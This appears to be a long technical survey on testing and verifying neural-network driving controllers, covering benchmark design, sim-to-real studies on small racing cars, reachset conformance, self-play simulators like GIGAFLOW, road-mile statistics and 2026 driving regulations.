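1. Publish the maps, the trained networks and one set of rules, including the order in which the program checks for walls and the goal. If a method needs the model in another language, run both versions on the same states and compare the next states.
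2. Fix one property, such as "starting at rest in this cell, the car cannot crash within 50 steps". Use the same noise rule for every method, with a probability for those that need one. Ask for crash probabilities as a separate task.
3. Calculate the true answer for every cell by exhaustive model checking, with a program that shares no code with the tools under test.
4. Plant faults. Train copies of a network to choose a wrong acceleration in selected states, and confirm by exhaustive checking that each fault can cause a crash. Include copies without faults, so that a tool can't score well by calling everything unsafe.
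5. Let developers tune their tools on practice maps, then fix all settings before they see the test maps. Give every tool the same computer, memory and time limit.
6. Put each result in one of five groups: correct proof, wrong proof, confirmed crash, false crash report, or undecided. For undecided cells, state whether the tool ran out of time or couldn't rule out a crash, and how many of them are in fact safe. List proofs for smaller starting sets separately.

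The planted faults should vary in rarity. At 20% noise, the car has a 0.008 probability of reaching a fault that requires three failed actions in a row. The probability falls to 0.000064 for a fault that requires six and to about one in two million for one that requires nine. With 18,445 runs, DSMC is practically certain to find the first fault, has a 69% chance of finding the second and a 1% chance of finding the third. A sound proof method must never label any of these cells safe, but it may leave many harmless cells undecided.

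Exhaustive checking will probably do best on the small maps, so the test should also include larger maps or traffic. When there are too many states to list, the true answer is unknown for most cells. Planting a fault can still give a known answer for some of them, because a recorded run that ends in a crash proves that its starting cell is unsafe.

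## Checking the results on small physical cars and in other simulators

A physical car can crash even when a safety proof is correct for the model, because the model may leave out something that affects how the car drives. The difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on a physical vehicle is called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers mostly study this gap on small-scale cars.

A driving skill carries over if a network that learned to get round a track in simulation also gets round a real one. A verdict about safety carries over if the real car crashes, or stays safe, in the situations where the simulation or the proof predicted it would. Testing a verdict takes four steps:

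1. State the prediction before the car runs, including the starting positions, the length of the drive and what counts as a failure.
2. Load the same network, with unchanged weights, onto the car.
3. Repeat each situation several times, because no two physical runs are exactly alike.
4. Compare the outcomes situation by situation.

The last step requires comparing individual tests as well as totals. If 20 of 100 tests fail in simulation and 20 fail on the car, the failure rates agree even if no test fails in both. It is also worse for a test to pass in simulation and fail on the car than the reverse, because the first leaves a danger undetected in simulation, while the second mostly wastes a developer's time.

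A proof about a network may also rest on assumptions that the simulator used for training does not follow. Prebet and colleagues, whose proof did not match the simulator highway-env, call this the "model2sim gap". A study of a small racing car largely avoided this gap by using the same equations for training and for the proof.

### A verified racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified networks for the F1/10, a racing car at one-tenth scale, and then ran them in a real hallway. The car drives round a square of corridors with right-angled right turns. Its throttle is constant, so the network only steers. With position $(x, y)$, speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and steering angle $\delta$, the model with its measured constants is

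$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \quad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{0.45}\tan\delta.$$

The car therefore approaches a top speed of 2.4 m/s. The model ignores sideways slip, which is small at such speeds.

The networks' only input comes from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams, of which the networks use 21, 41 or 61. If a wall is at distance $d$ and a beam leaves at an angle $\varphi$ from the shortest line to it, the sensor should measure $d/\cos\varphi$. Beams that run almost along a wall make verification hard. For a wall 0.7 metres away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading at 80° by 44 centimetres and the reading straight at the wall by only a tenth of a millimetre. Near a corner, a small change in position can also decide which wall a beam hits, so the verifier has to follow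 each possibility separately. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that take 21 beams as input and have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. They used two reinforcement learning methods for continuous steering, DDPG and its successor TD3, which trains a second value network to make learning more stable. They gave a reward of 10 for each step without a crash and subtracted a penalty for sharp steering on the straights, because smooth steering is easier to verify.

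The goal was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. The tool, Verisig, used reachability analysis. It split the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and, where the proof failed, into pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres.

It proved the property for ten of the twelve networks. The slowest proof needed 100 pieces averaging 4.7 hours each, or about 19 days on one processor core, although the pieces can run in parallel. The network accounted for 5% to 20% of the time, and the car and its LiDAR for the rest.

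The study puts the limit of the method at around 40 LiDAR beams, but even the 41-beam proof was incomplete. For the smaller 41-beam network, with 64 units per layer, Verisig finished 98 of the proof's 100 pieces, and the researchers stopped the other two after 24 hours. Verisig could not verify the larger 41-beam network or either of the 61-beam networks. The other tools available at the time could not express the LiDAR model.

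### 240 runs in a real hallway

The researchers then used each of the twelve networks to drive a car in a hallway with the same dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. Each run lasted seven seconds, as in the proof.

| Network (hidden units per layer) | Width of pieces in the proof | Hours per piece | Crashes in 10 runs, covered | Crashes in 10 runs, uncovered |
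|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 (64) | 0.2 cm | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |
| DDPG 2 (64) | 0.5 cm | 1.6 | 1 | 8 |
| DDPG 3 (64) | Not proved | – | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG 4 (128) | 0.2 cm | 4.7 | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG 5 (128) | 0.2 cm | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| DDPG 6 (128) | Not proved | – | 1 | 10 |
| TD3 1 (64) | 0.5 cm | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| TD3 2 (64) | 0.5 cm | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |
| TD3 3 (64) | 0.5 cm | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |
| TD3 4 (128) | 0.5 cm | 6.4 | 1 | 1 |
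| TD3 5 (128) | 0.5 cm | 5.9 | 1 | 5 |
| TD3 6 (128) | 0.5 cm | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified networks drove safely in 90 of 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting. But the two unverified networks crashed only once in 20 runs, so verification did not distinguish safer networks from more dangerous ones. The runs are better evidence that the model described the covered hallway well. When the car stood still, more than 90% of the beams that were not reflected away came within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction.

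With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks crashed in 36 of 100 runs, and one network crashed in all of its runs. A laser beam that hits a shiny surface at an angle can bounce away instead of returning, and the sensor then reports open space where there is a wall. The network may receive a distance of 5 metres for a wall less than a metre away and steer toward the apparent gap. Such faults also caused the remaining crashes in the covered hallway. These crashes don't refute the proofs, because the proofs assume that each beam measures the true distance.

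The training method predicted crashes in the uncovered hallway better than the proof did. TD3 networks crashed in 10 of 60 runs and DDPG networks in 38 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network whose proof needs narrower pieces is less robust to disturbances. Among the DDPG networks, however, the one proved with the widest pieces crashed in 8 of 10 runs, and the three that needed narrower pieces crashed in 18 of 30. (Ten runs are also too few to rank individual networks.)

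The researchers reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five random beams around the corner. Four networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The simulated results ranked the networks consistently with the hallway runs, although the researchers had chosen which fault to simulate after seeing the crashes. They could not train a network that was robust to missing beams, even with random starting positions and noise added to the measurements, because a missing beam changes an input by metres. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated the missing beams as adversarial noise, so the model to be verified includes the fault.

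### A real track and its virtual copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared many more situations, using tests instead of proofs. They used the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale car with a camera, and a simulator built to match it. Their track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They copied a photograph of it into the simulator and matched the real camera's position, field of view and frame rate.

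The study tested three image networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, that steer by imitating a human driver. It trained one version of each on 30 laps driven by hand in the simulator and another on 30 laps driven on the real track. Because no network was moved from the simulator to the car, the results show how far the findings of a virtual project match those of a parallel physical one. Some of the differences may come from the training images.

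All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track, and three measures of their driving carried over to different degrees:

- **Steering angle:** The distributions in the simulator and on the car showed no statistically significant difference.
- **Distance from the centre of the road:** The distributions differed significantly for all three networks, strongly for Chauffeur but negligibly for Epoch. The real car took less smooth paths and corrected its steering more often.
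- **Uncertainty:** This was higher on the real car. To measure it, the researchers ran each image through the network repeatedly with some units switched off at random, then calculated how much the steering varied.

Similar distributions of steering angles can thus produce different paths, because a distribution omits the order of the commands, and a left turn half a second late puts the car in a different place. The physical car could not measure its own position on the road, so another network estimated it from the images with an average error of 2.3 centimetres. Errors in these estimates may account for part of the measured difference.

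The researchers then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as adding fog or blur, at five strengths each. With three networks, this gave 285 one-lap tests in each environment. The table shows how often the car left the track and did not recover.

| Corruption | Tests | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, colour saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
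| Lower image quality | 45 | 6 | 8 |

Noise, weather and image quality caused about as many of these failures in the simulator as on the real car. Blur and changes in light caused many more on the real car. The totals including failures from which the car recovered were close, at 197 in the simulator and 206 on the real car, but the real car recovered much less often.

The physical and simulated cars got the same severity score, which includes where on the track the failure happened, in 58% of the tests. The score was worse for the physical car in 27% and worse for the simulated car in 15%. Pass or fail results matched more often, in roughly 85% of tests, calculated from the published totals. Given the two failure rates, about 59% would be expected to match by chance. The physical car still failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed.

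Adversarial attacks, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than on the real cars. Stocco and colleagues added a calculated disturbance to every image to push the steering to one side. The simulated cars failed 32 of 36 such tests and the real ones 22. No attack was more severe on the real car, so the simulator did not understate the danger in these tests. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone, though their evidence comes from one method of attack on one track.

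The researchers also tried to reduce the number of physical tests. Of the 86 tests passed in simulation, they selected those in which the network's uncertainty was above its median. This left out 44 tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures on the real car. The four missed failures were all severe. They make up 16% of the failures, but the study reports 5% missed because it divides by all 86 tests. It also puts the saving at about 13 hours, but 44 tests would take less than four hours at its stated average of five minutes per test.

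### Replacing one part at a time

When results differ between the simulator and the car, the cause may be the images or the motion. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the two on a small car based on the Donkey Car design. They added two set-ups between full simulation and a fully real drive. In the first, the physical car moves through the room but the driving system receives simulated images. In the second, called mixed reality, the driving system receives real sensor data with simulated objects inserted.

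The tests covered a camera network trained only on real images and a conventional system that finds obstacles with a LiDAR-like depth sensor and then plans a path. Both passed every run on an easy course. The table shows the failures in harder tests.

| Test | Simulation | Real motion, simulated images | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
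| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional system, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

In the first row, real motion did not help but real images did, so the simulated images caused the false alarms. This network was trained only on real images, which is probably why it did worse in the simulator than the separately trained networks in *Mind the Gap!*. In the other two rows, real failures did not show up in the simulator. When the researchers gave the conventional system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system passed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track, so its failures came from detecting obstacles.

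The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. Its left turns had a radius about 45% too small, but its right turns were much closer to the real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the developers calibrated the simulator on right turns. With so few runs, only the contrast in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Tests that fail in only one simulator

Physical tests are slow, so some researchers first compare several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three bends where the same network kept the car in its lane in the Udacity simulator but let it drift out in BeamNG and Donkey Car. The researchers treat failures that occur in only some simulators as probable simulator faults.

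Their method, MultiSim, looks for roads on which the network fails in two simulators at once:

1. It generates 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. It drives every road in both simulators and records the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane.
3. It favours roads with large distances in both simulators, similar results between them, and shapes unlike those already tried.
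4. It combines and alters the best roads to produce new ones, and repeats the process until the time runs out.

A road counts as a failure if the car leaves its lane in both simulators. To check these failures, the researchers ran a sample of them five times each in the third simulator and called a failure valid if it occurred every time. (The repetitions are necessary because even a single simulator can give different results for the same test.)

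On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% of those found with one simulator. Part of this advantage comes from how validity was defined, because a failure found with one simulator had to recur in both of the others, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. Searching in each simulator separately and combining the results afterwards produced 65% valid failures.

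The best pair of simulators depended on the network. For DAVE-2, 99% of the failures shared by BeamNG and Donkey were valid, compared with 55% for BeamNG and Udacity. For TCP, a network that combines the camera image with a planned path, about 25% were valid for BeamNG and Donkey and about 80% for BeamNG and Udacity. Without a third simulator, someone using BeamNG and Donkey couldn't have known that agreement between the two was reliable for DAVE-2 but not for TCP.

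To save time, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether the simulators would disagree, and skipped roads where the predicted probability was above 0.7. This raised the average number of valid failures from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but made little difference for the other two networks. The skipped roads tended to be borderline cases, where a small difference in steering or grip decides whether the car passes or fails.

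Keeping only the failures that several simulators reproduce can discard real dangers. If each of two simulators independently reproduces a real fault with probability 0.7, requiring both to reproduce it discards 51% of such faults. The filter also removes a failure that only the more accurate simulator reproduces. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, such as reflective surfaces, their agreement provides no evidence about it. In the third row of Lambertenghi and colleagues' results, a second simulator that also had perfect sensors would probably also have made the system look safe.

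The "valid" failures are also still predictions, because Sorokin and colleagues confirmed them in a simulator, not on a car. An earlier version of the idea, *Two is Better Than One* (2023), used BeamNG and Udacity to predict failures in the Donkey Car simulator, which stood in for the physical car. It justified using the simulator this way by showing that real and simulated steering angles matched closely. But in *Mind the Gap!*, steering angles matched even though the cars' paths did not.

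### Skills and verdicts in recent experiments

Recent work on small cars mostly concerns driving skill. The F1/10 platform, later written F1TENTH, is now called RoboRacer, as in the survey *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025). In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), a network trained in simulation drove a one-tenth-scale car on unfamiliar real tracks without further training. Its average lap times ranged from 9.1 to 9.6 seconds. The network also took a right-angled corner smoothly at 1, 3 and 5 m/s.

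*Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) tested overtaking, a more difficult skill, on a real track 9 metres long. The network needed no major changes before it raced against another car, but the researchers had to allow for communication delays that made the steering respond late. The proof for the F1/10 car did not include such delays.

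Other experiments correct the simulator with real data. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) used Duckietown, a miniature town for small wheeled robots. The researchers trained a model of the robot's surroundings in simulation, then used recordings from the real robot to learn a correction to the model's predictions. The resulting policy followed the lane on the real track. The recordings did not need reward labels, which score how well the robot is driving.

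Two platforms make systematic comparisons easier. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) compares policies trained in two simulators by running them on a physical car. One simulator uses a flat model of the car's motion, and the other also includes suspension and the shift of weight between wheels. *NeoRacer* (2026) presents a 1:12-scale car that runs the same code as its simulator, so researchers can calculate the gap between the two from matching logs. With either platform, they could also record a safety prediction for each starting position and then count the crashes from that position.

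Some recent work produces the kind of result that such a test needs. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) includes an F1Tenth car in a miniature city. The researchers used 400 labelled photographs of the city to adapt an image generator from CARLA. A verifier then checked, for each of 2,000 random starting states, whether the car would stay in its lane for a given number of steps, whatever image the generator produced. By the error formula used for sampled runs, the share of starts that pass can overstate the true share by about 0.03 at 95% confidence, so even if every start passed, safety would be guaranteed from only about 97% of starts. The guarantee applies only to the generator's 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images, and the study does not compare it with crashes of the physical car.

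Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a policy and testing it statistically, gradually enlarging the region of conditions in which it meets its safety and performance requirements. They report that the size of this region indicates the policy's quality before deployment. A developer could use the size to choose between two policies for a robot, but it does not give the probability that the chosen policy will crash the robot.

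## Judging what carries over to full-size vehicles

A result from a toy driving environment may be a proof, a measured probability or a finding about a method. For each kind of result to carry over, the toy must share different features with a full-size vehicle.

### What each kind of result needs

A proof carries over to a full-size vehicle if and only if its model over-approximates the vehicle and its surroundings, meaning that every real drive is also possible in the model. No proof on Racetrack meets this condition, because a real car's speed doesn't change by exactly zero or one unit per step.

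The highway proof by Prebet and colleagues comes much closer, since it covers anything the car in front can do within the limits that an engineer enters, but those limits have to be right. With equal brakes and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, two cars at 30 m/s needed a gap of 15 metres. If worn tyres on a wet road mean the network's car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the car ahead still manages 6, the network's car needs 127.5 metres to stop and the other needs 75, so the safe gap is 52.5 metres. An engineer can enter 4 instead of 6 for the network's car and get a valid guarantee, but other drivers will be tempted to fill such a large gap. The model has only one lane, so it doesn't include a car that cuts in.

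A measured crash probability carries over only if states and noise occur as they do on the road. For a whole journey, it is

$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, p(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of drives that start in state $s$ and $p(s)$ is the crash probability from there. Racetrack's crash maps start the car at rest in every open cell, but few real drives begin at rest in the middle of a bend. The noise affects $p(s)$. On Barto-big, the same network reached the goal less often when Gros and colleagues raised the noise from 20% to 50%.

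A toy environment with the right average noise can still give the wrong crash probability. Suppose a car crashes only if three attempts to brake fail in a row. If each attempt has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, the crash probability is $0.2^3 = 0.008$. But if actions never fail on half of all days and fail 40% of the time on the other half, when the road is slippery, the average is still 20% and the crash probability is $0.5 \times 0.4^3 = 0.032$, four times as high.

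A finding about a method may carry over even if neither condition holds. On Barto-big, 20,000 additional training episodes raised the average return but created a weak spot near the start, which shows that a network with a rising learning curve is not necessarily improving everywhere. The probable causes, averaging and shared weights, also exist in large driving networks, so developers should look for the same fault there, but they can't infer its frequency from the toy environment. Rankings of methods also carry over less well. Deep Q-learning's lead over imitation, for example, depended partly on the choice of expert.

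### Conformance testing

Engineers can check the condition for proofs by conformance testing. They start the car and the model in the same state, give both the same commands and compare the results. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) uses a program to search for the starting states and commands that produce the largest difference it can find. Ordinary drives would probably reveal only small differences.

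Closeness alone doesn't transfer a proof. The model's possible outcomes have to contain the car's, a property called reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines it as

$$\mathcal{Y}^{(m)}_k(\text{car}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}^{(m)}_k(\text{model})$$

for every time step $k$ and every test case $m$, which consists of a starting state and a series of commands. $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all measurements that can occur. By a theorem the paper cites, this property is both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the car.

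If a measurement falls outside what the model allows, engineers enlarge the model to include it. Suppose the model's car brakes at exactly 6 m/s², so one second of braking slows it from 20 to 14 m/s. In ten tests, the real car ends at speeds between 13.8 and 14.9 m/s, so it braked at 5.1 to 6.2 m/s². The smallest enlargement allows any braking rate in this range. From 30 m/s, the model's car may now need 88 metres to stop instead of 75, and engineers have to redo any proof that relied on the shorter distance.

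A real car needs many such ranges, and making them all wide would cause false alarms. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes a program that chooses them for robots that touch objects. An inner calculation fits the disturbance sets to the measured runs for given values of the model's other parameters. An outer calculation then adjusts those parameters to improve the fit.

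A finite number of tests can refute reachset conformance but can't prove it, however well the model fits them. After ten braking tests, there is a one in eleven chance that the car brakes more weakly in an eleventh test under the same conditions than in any of the first ten. If the eleventh test is on ice, it almost certainly will.

The safety proof has to compute reachable sets with the same method as the conformance check or a looser one. If the check uses a tool that computes loose sets, it may accept a measured run that lies outside the model's true set, and a tighter tool would later leave that run out of the proof. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents reachset-conformant models as a systematic way to obtain the over-approximations that safety proofs need.

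### GIGAFLOW

The strongest evidence that a network can learn useful driving in a simple simulator comes from GIGAFLOW, developed at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a network through self-play, without any human driving data. The same network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and it learns from all their experience. Each has its own destination and randomly chosen reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. None can see the others' destinations or weights.

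One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, it cost under $8,000.

GIGAFLOW is fast because it leaves out much of real driving, including camera images. During training, the network receives the positions, sizes and velocities of the 20 nearest road users, along with points on the lanes and road edges. It chooses among 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The simulator detects collisions but doesn't simulate their physical effects. All the training roads are distorted versions of eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road in total.

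Without further training, the network beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. The scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from recorded traffic and last 8 to 14 seconds. The network had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 202 collisions and judged that the network could have avoided only five. They attributed most of the others to faulty starting positions or the behaviour of the simulated traffic.

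The other cars in both benchmarks followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the traffic formula whose cars rarely brake hard in highway-env. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers".

In a longer simulation, the network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that US drivers average 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The figures aren't comparable, because every simulated driver used the same network, which was set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the noise.

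In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a real car. They trained two networks, each with about a tenth as many weights as GIGAFLOW's. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines route progress with penalties for infractions.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, Transformer network | Tartu, simpler network |
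|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard routes, driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |

GIGAFLOW had an advantage in CARLA because it had trained on variants of CARLA's maps. The Tartu networks also had less training. Their reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. As on Racetrack, the fault did not show up in the return, because the car avoided the penalty.

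Even moving to another simulator required a change in training. The Tartu networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without including this variation in the network's inputs.

### Full-size vehicles

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) notes that few simulator-trained driving policies have reached real vehicles. Two reports from September 2026 describe exceptions.

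*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator that somewhat resembles Racetrack. Its random maps are made of square cells marked drivable, semi-drivable (such as grass) or non-drivable, although the car moves continuously. On a real vehicle, a separate network turns camera and laser data into the same kind of map. Two full-size vehicles drove a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, partly off-road and at up to 33.6 km/h.

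In these vehicles, the policy drives a virtual car in an onboard simulator, and a conventional controller keeps the real vehicle as close to the virtual one as possible. Steinecker and colleagues considered it unsafe to let the policy control the vehicles directly because the simulator leaves out time delays, friction and other effects.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a policy trained with self-play that drove a small fleet in real traffic. Separate systems detected other road users and mapped the lanes. The developers mixed recorded outputs of the car's perception system into the training data to prepare the policy for mistakes by these systems. The report mentions a demonstration on a crowded city road but doesn't give the distance driven or the number of interventions, so it is little help in judging how safely the policy drives.

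Neither test shows that a verification result holds on the road. A driver can succeed despite errors in the model because it keeps correcting for where the car has actually gone. The same errors can make a proof wrong about the real car, and a test drive may never reach the situations where the proof fails. By the rule for zero observed failures, 17.3 km without an intervention is compatible with one intervention every 5.8 km.

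Even if someone proved that MILER's virtual car always stays more than two metres from obstacles, the real vehicle would be safe only if it never strayed more than two metres from the virtual one and the map showed every obstacle. Steinecker and colleagues use a maximum expected distance between the two vehicles when they crop the map, but it is not a proven limit. Engineers would have to test whether the vehicles stay within it at different speeds and on different surfaces.

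### Objections and replies

Racetrack and GIGAFLOW give the network information that a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Pictura* (2026) argues that few if any on-board sensors can supply what GIGAFLOW's agents receive. It instead draws boxes and lanes from the driver's viewpoint, without realistic surfaces, to keep self-play fast. MILER addresses the problem with a separate perception network, while Baier and colleagues leave it until last. These approaches help with training, but a proof about the whole car still needs a bound on perception errors, and nobody has proven one for a real camera in traffic.

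Other road users are also hard to model. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce "effective but alien driving conventions incompatible with people". For example, in the Tartu experiments, Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. This works between copies of the same network, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

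Cornelisse and colleagues respond by adding a small amount of human driving data. Prebet and colleagues' worst-case approach needs no such data but is harder to use with several lanes, because no policy could be proved safe while overtaking if a car in the next lane might swerve at any moment.

Toy networks are also small. GIGAFLOW's network has six million weights, about a thousand times as many as the standard Racetrack network. Sampling and some methods for proving things about single decisions work on large networks, but proofs about whole drives have mostly been limited to much smaller ones.

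The hardest objection to answer is that real roads produce events nobody thought to model. Baier and colleagues accept that trust in a driving system depends heavily on the quality of the abstraction. They propose adding features one at a time. This can show which feature invalidates a result, but it covers only events that someone thinks to add.

Another approach is to check the model's assumptions during the drive. Prebet and colleagues use ModelPlex, which derives a formula from the safety proof. A program can use this formula to check each of the network's choices and to detect when the surroundings stop behaving as modelled. Detecting this change doesn't make the car safe, because the proof that the emergency response works relies on the same assumptions.

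Developers can also make rare conflicts common in simulation. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, gives the example of telling 60% of simulated drivers to change lanes at once. But PlusAI says a learning system "isn't a safety case on its own", and a separate safety layer checks each path its system proposes.

### Why road miles are slow evidence

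Road tests avoid the problem of an inaccurate model, and they are fairly quick for common events. If human drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, a fleet needs to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h would cover that distance in 26 days.

Deaths are much rarer. Suppose human driving causes one death per 130 million km, roughly the recent US rate. The same fleet then needs about 390 million km without a death, which takes

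$$\frac{3 \times 130{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 24 \times 365 \times 40} \approx 11\ \text{years}.$$

Even 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total, is only about 320 million km.

A fleet that is only somewhat safer than human drivers will probably cause deaths during such a long test. If its true death rate is 20% lower, it must drive about 8.8 billion km to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 68 deaths and the fleet about 54. The hundred cars would take 250 years to drive that far, and their developers would change the software many times before then.

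GIGAFLOW can simulate 390 million km of driving in 54 hours, but that distance is evidence about real road deaths only if situations, errors and road users occur in the simulation as they do on real roads.

### What regulators require of simulations

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations consist of two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185.

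The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to combine simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. They must also monitor vehicles after they enter service and submit a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

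According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must show that all their test methods are credible, including track and road tests. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The law firm Sidley notes that the draft relies on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures. Reporting a low simulated crash rate therefore isn't enough to satisfy the rules.

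The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires a credibility assessment if manufacturers use virtual tools. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the assessment criteria include the team's experience, supporting evidence and traceable documentation. The paper calls the regulation a useful baseline but finds it general and qualitative. It adds that existing credibility frameworks assess models individually, whereas a vehicle simulation combines many. For example, a tyre model and a brake model may each pass their tests but give the wrong stopping distance when combined.

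Racetrack leaves out far too much to meet these requirements as a simulation of a particular car. It could support the narrower claim in a safety case that a verifier or a sampling tool works. A manufacturer that relies on such a tool needs evidence for this claim, and can test the tool on a toy road where the correct answers are known.
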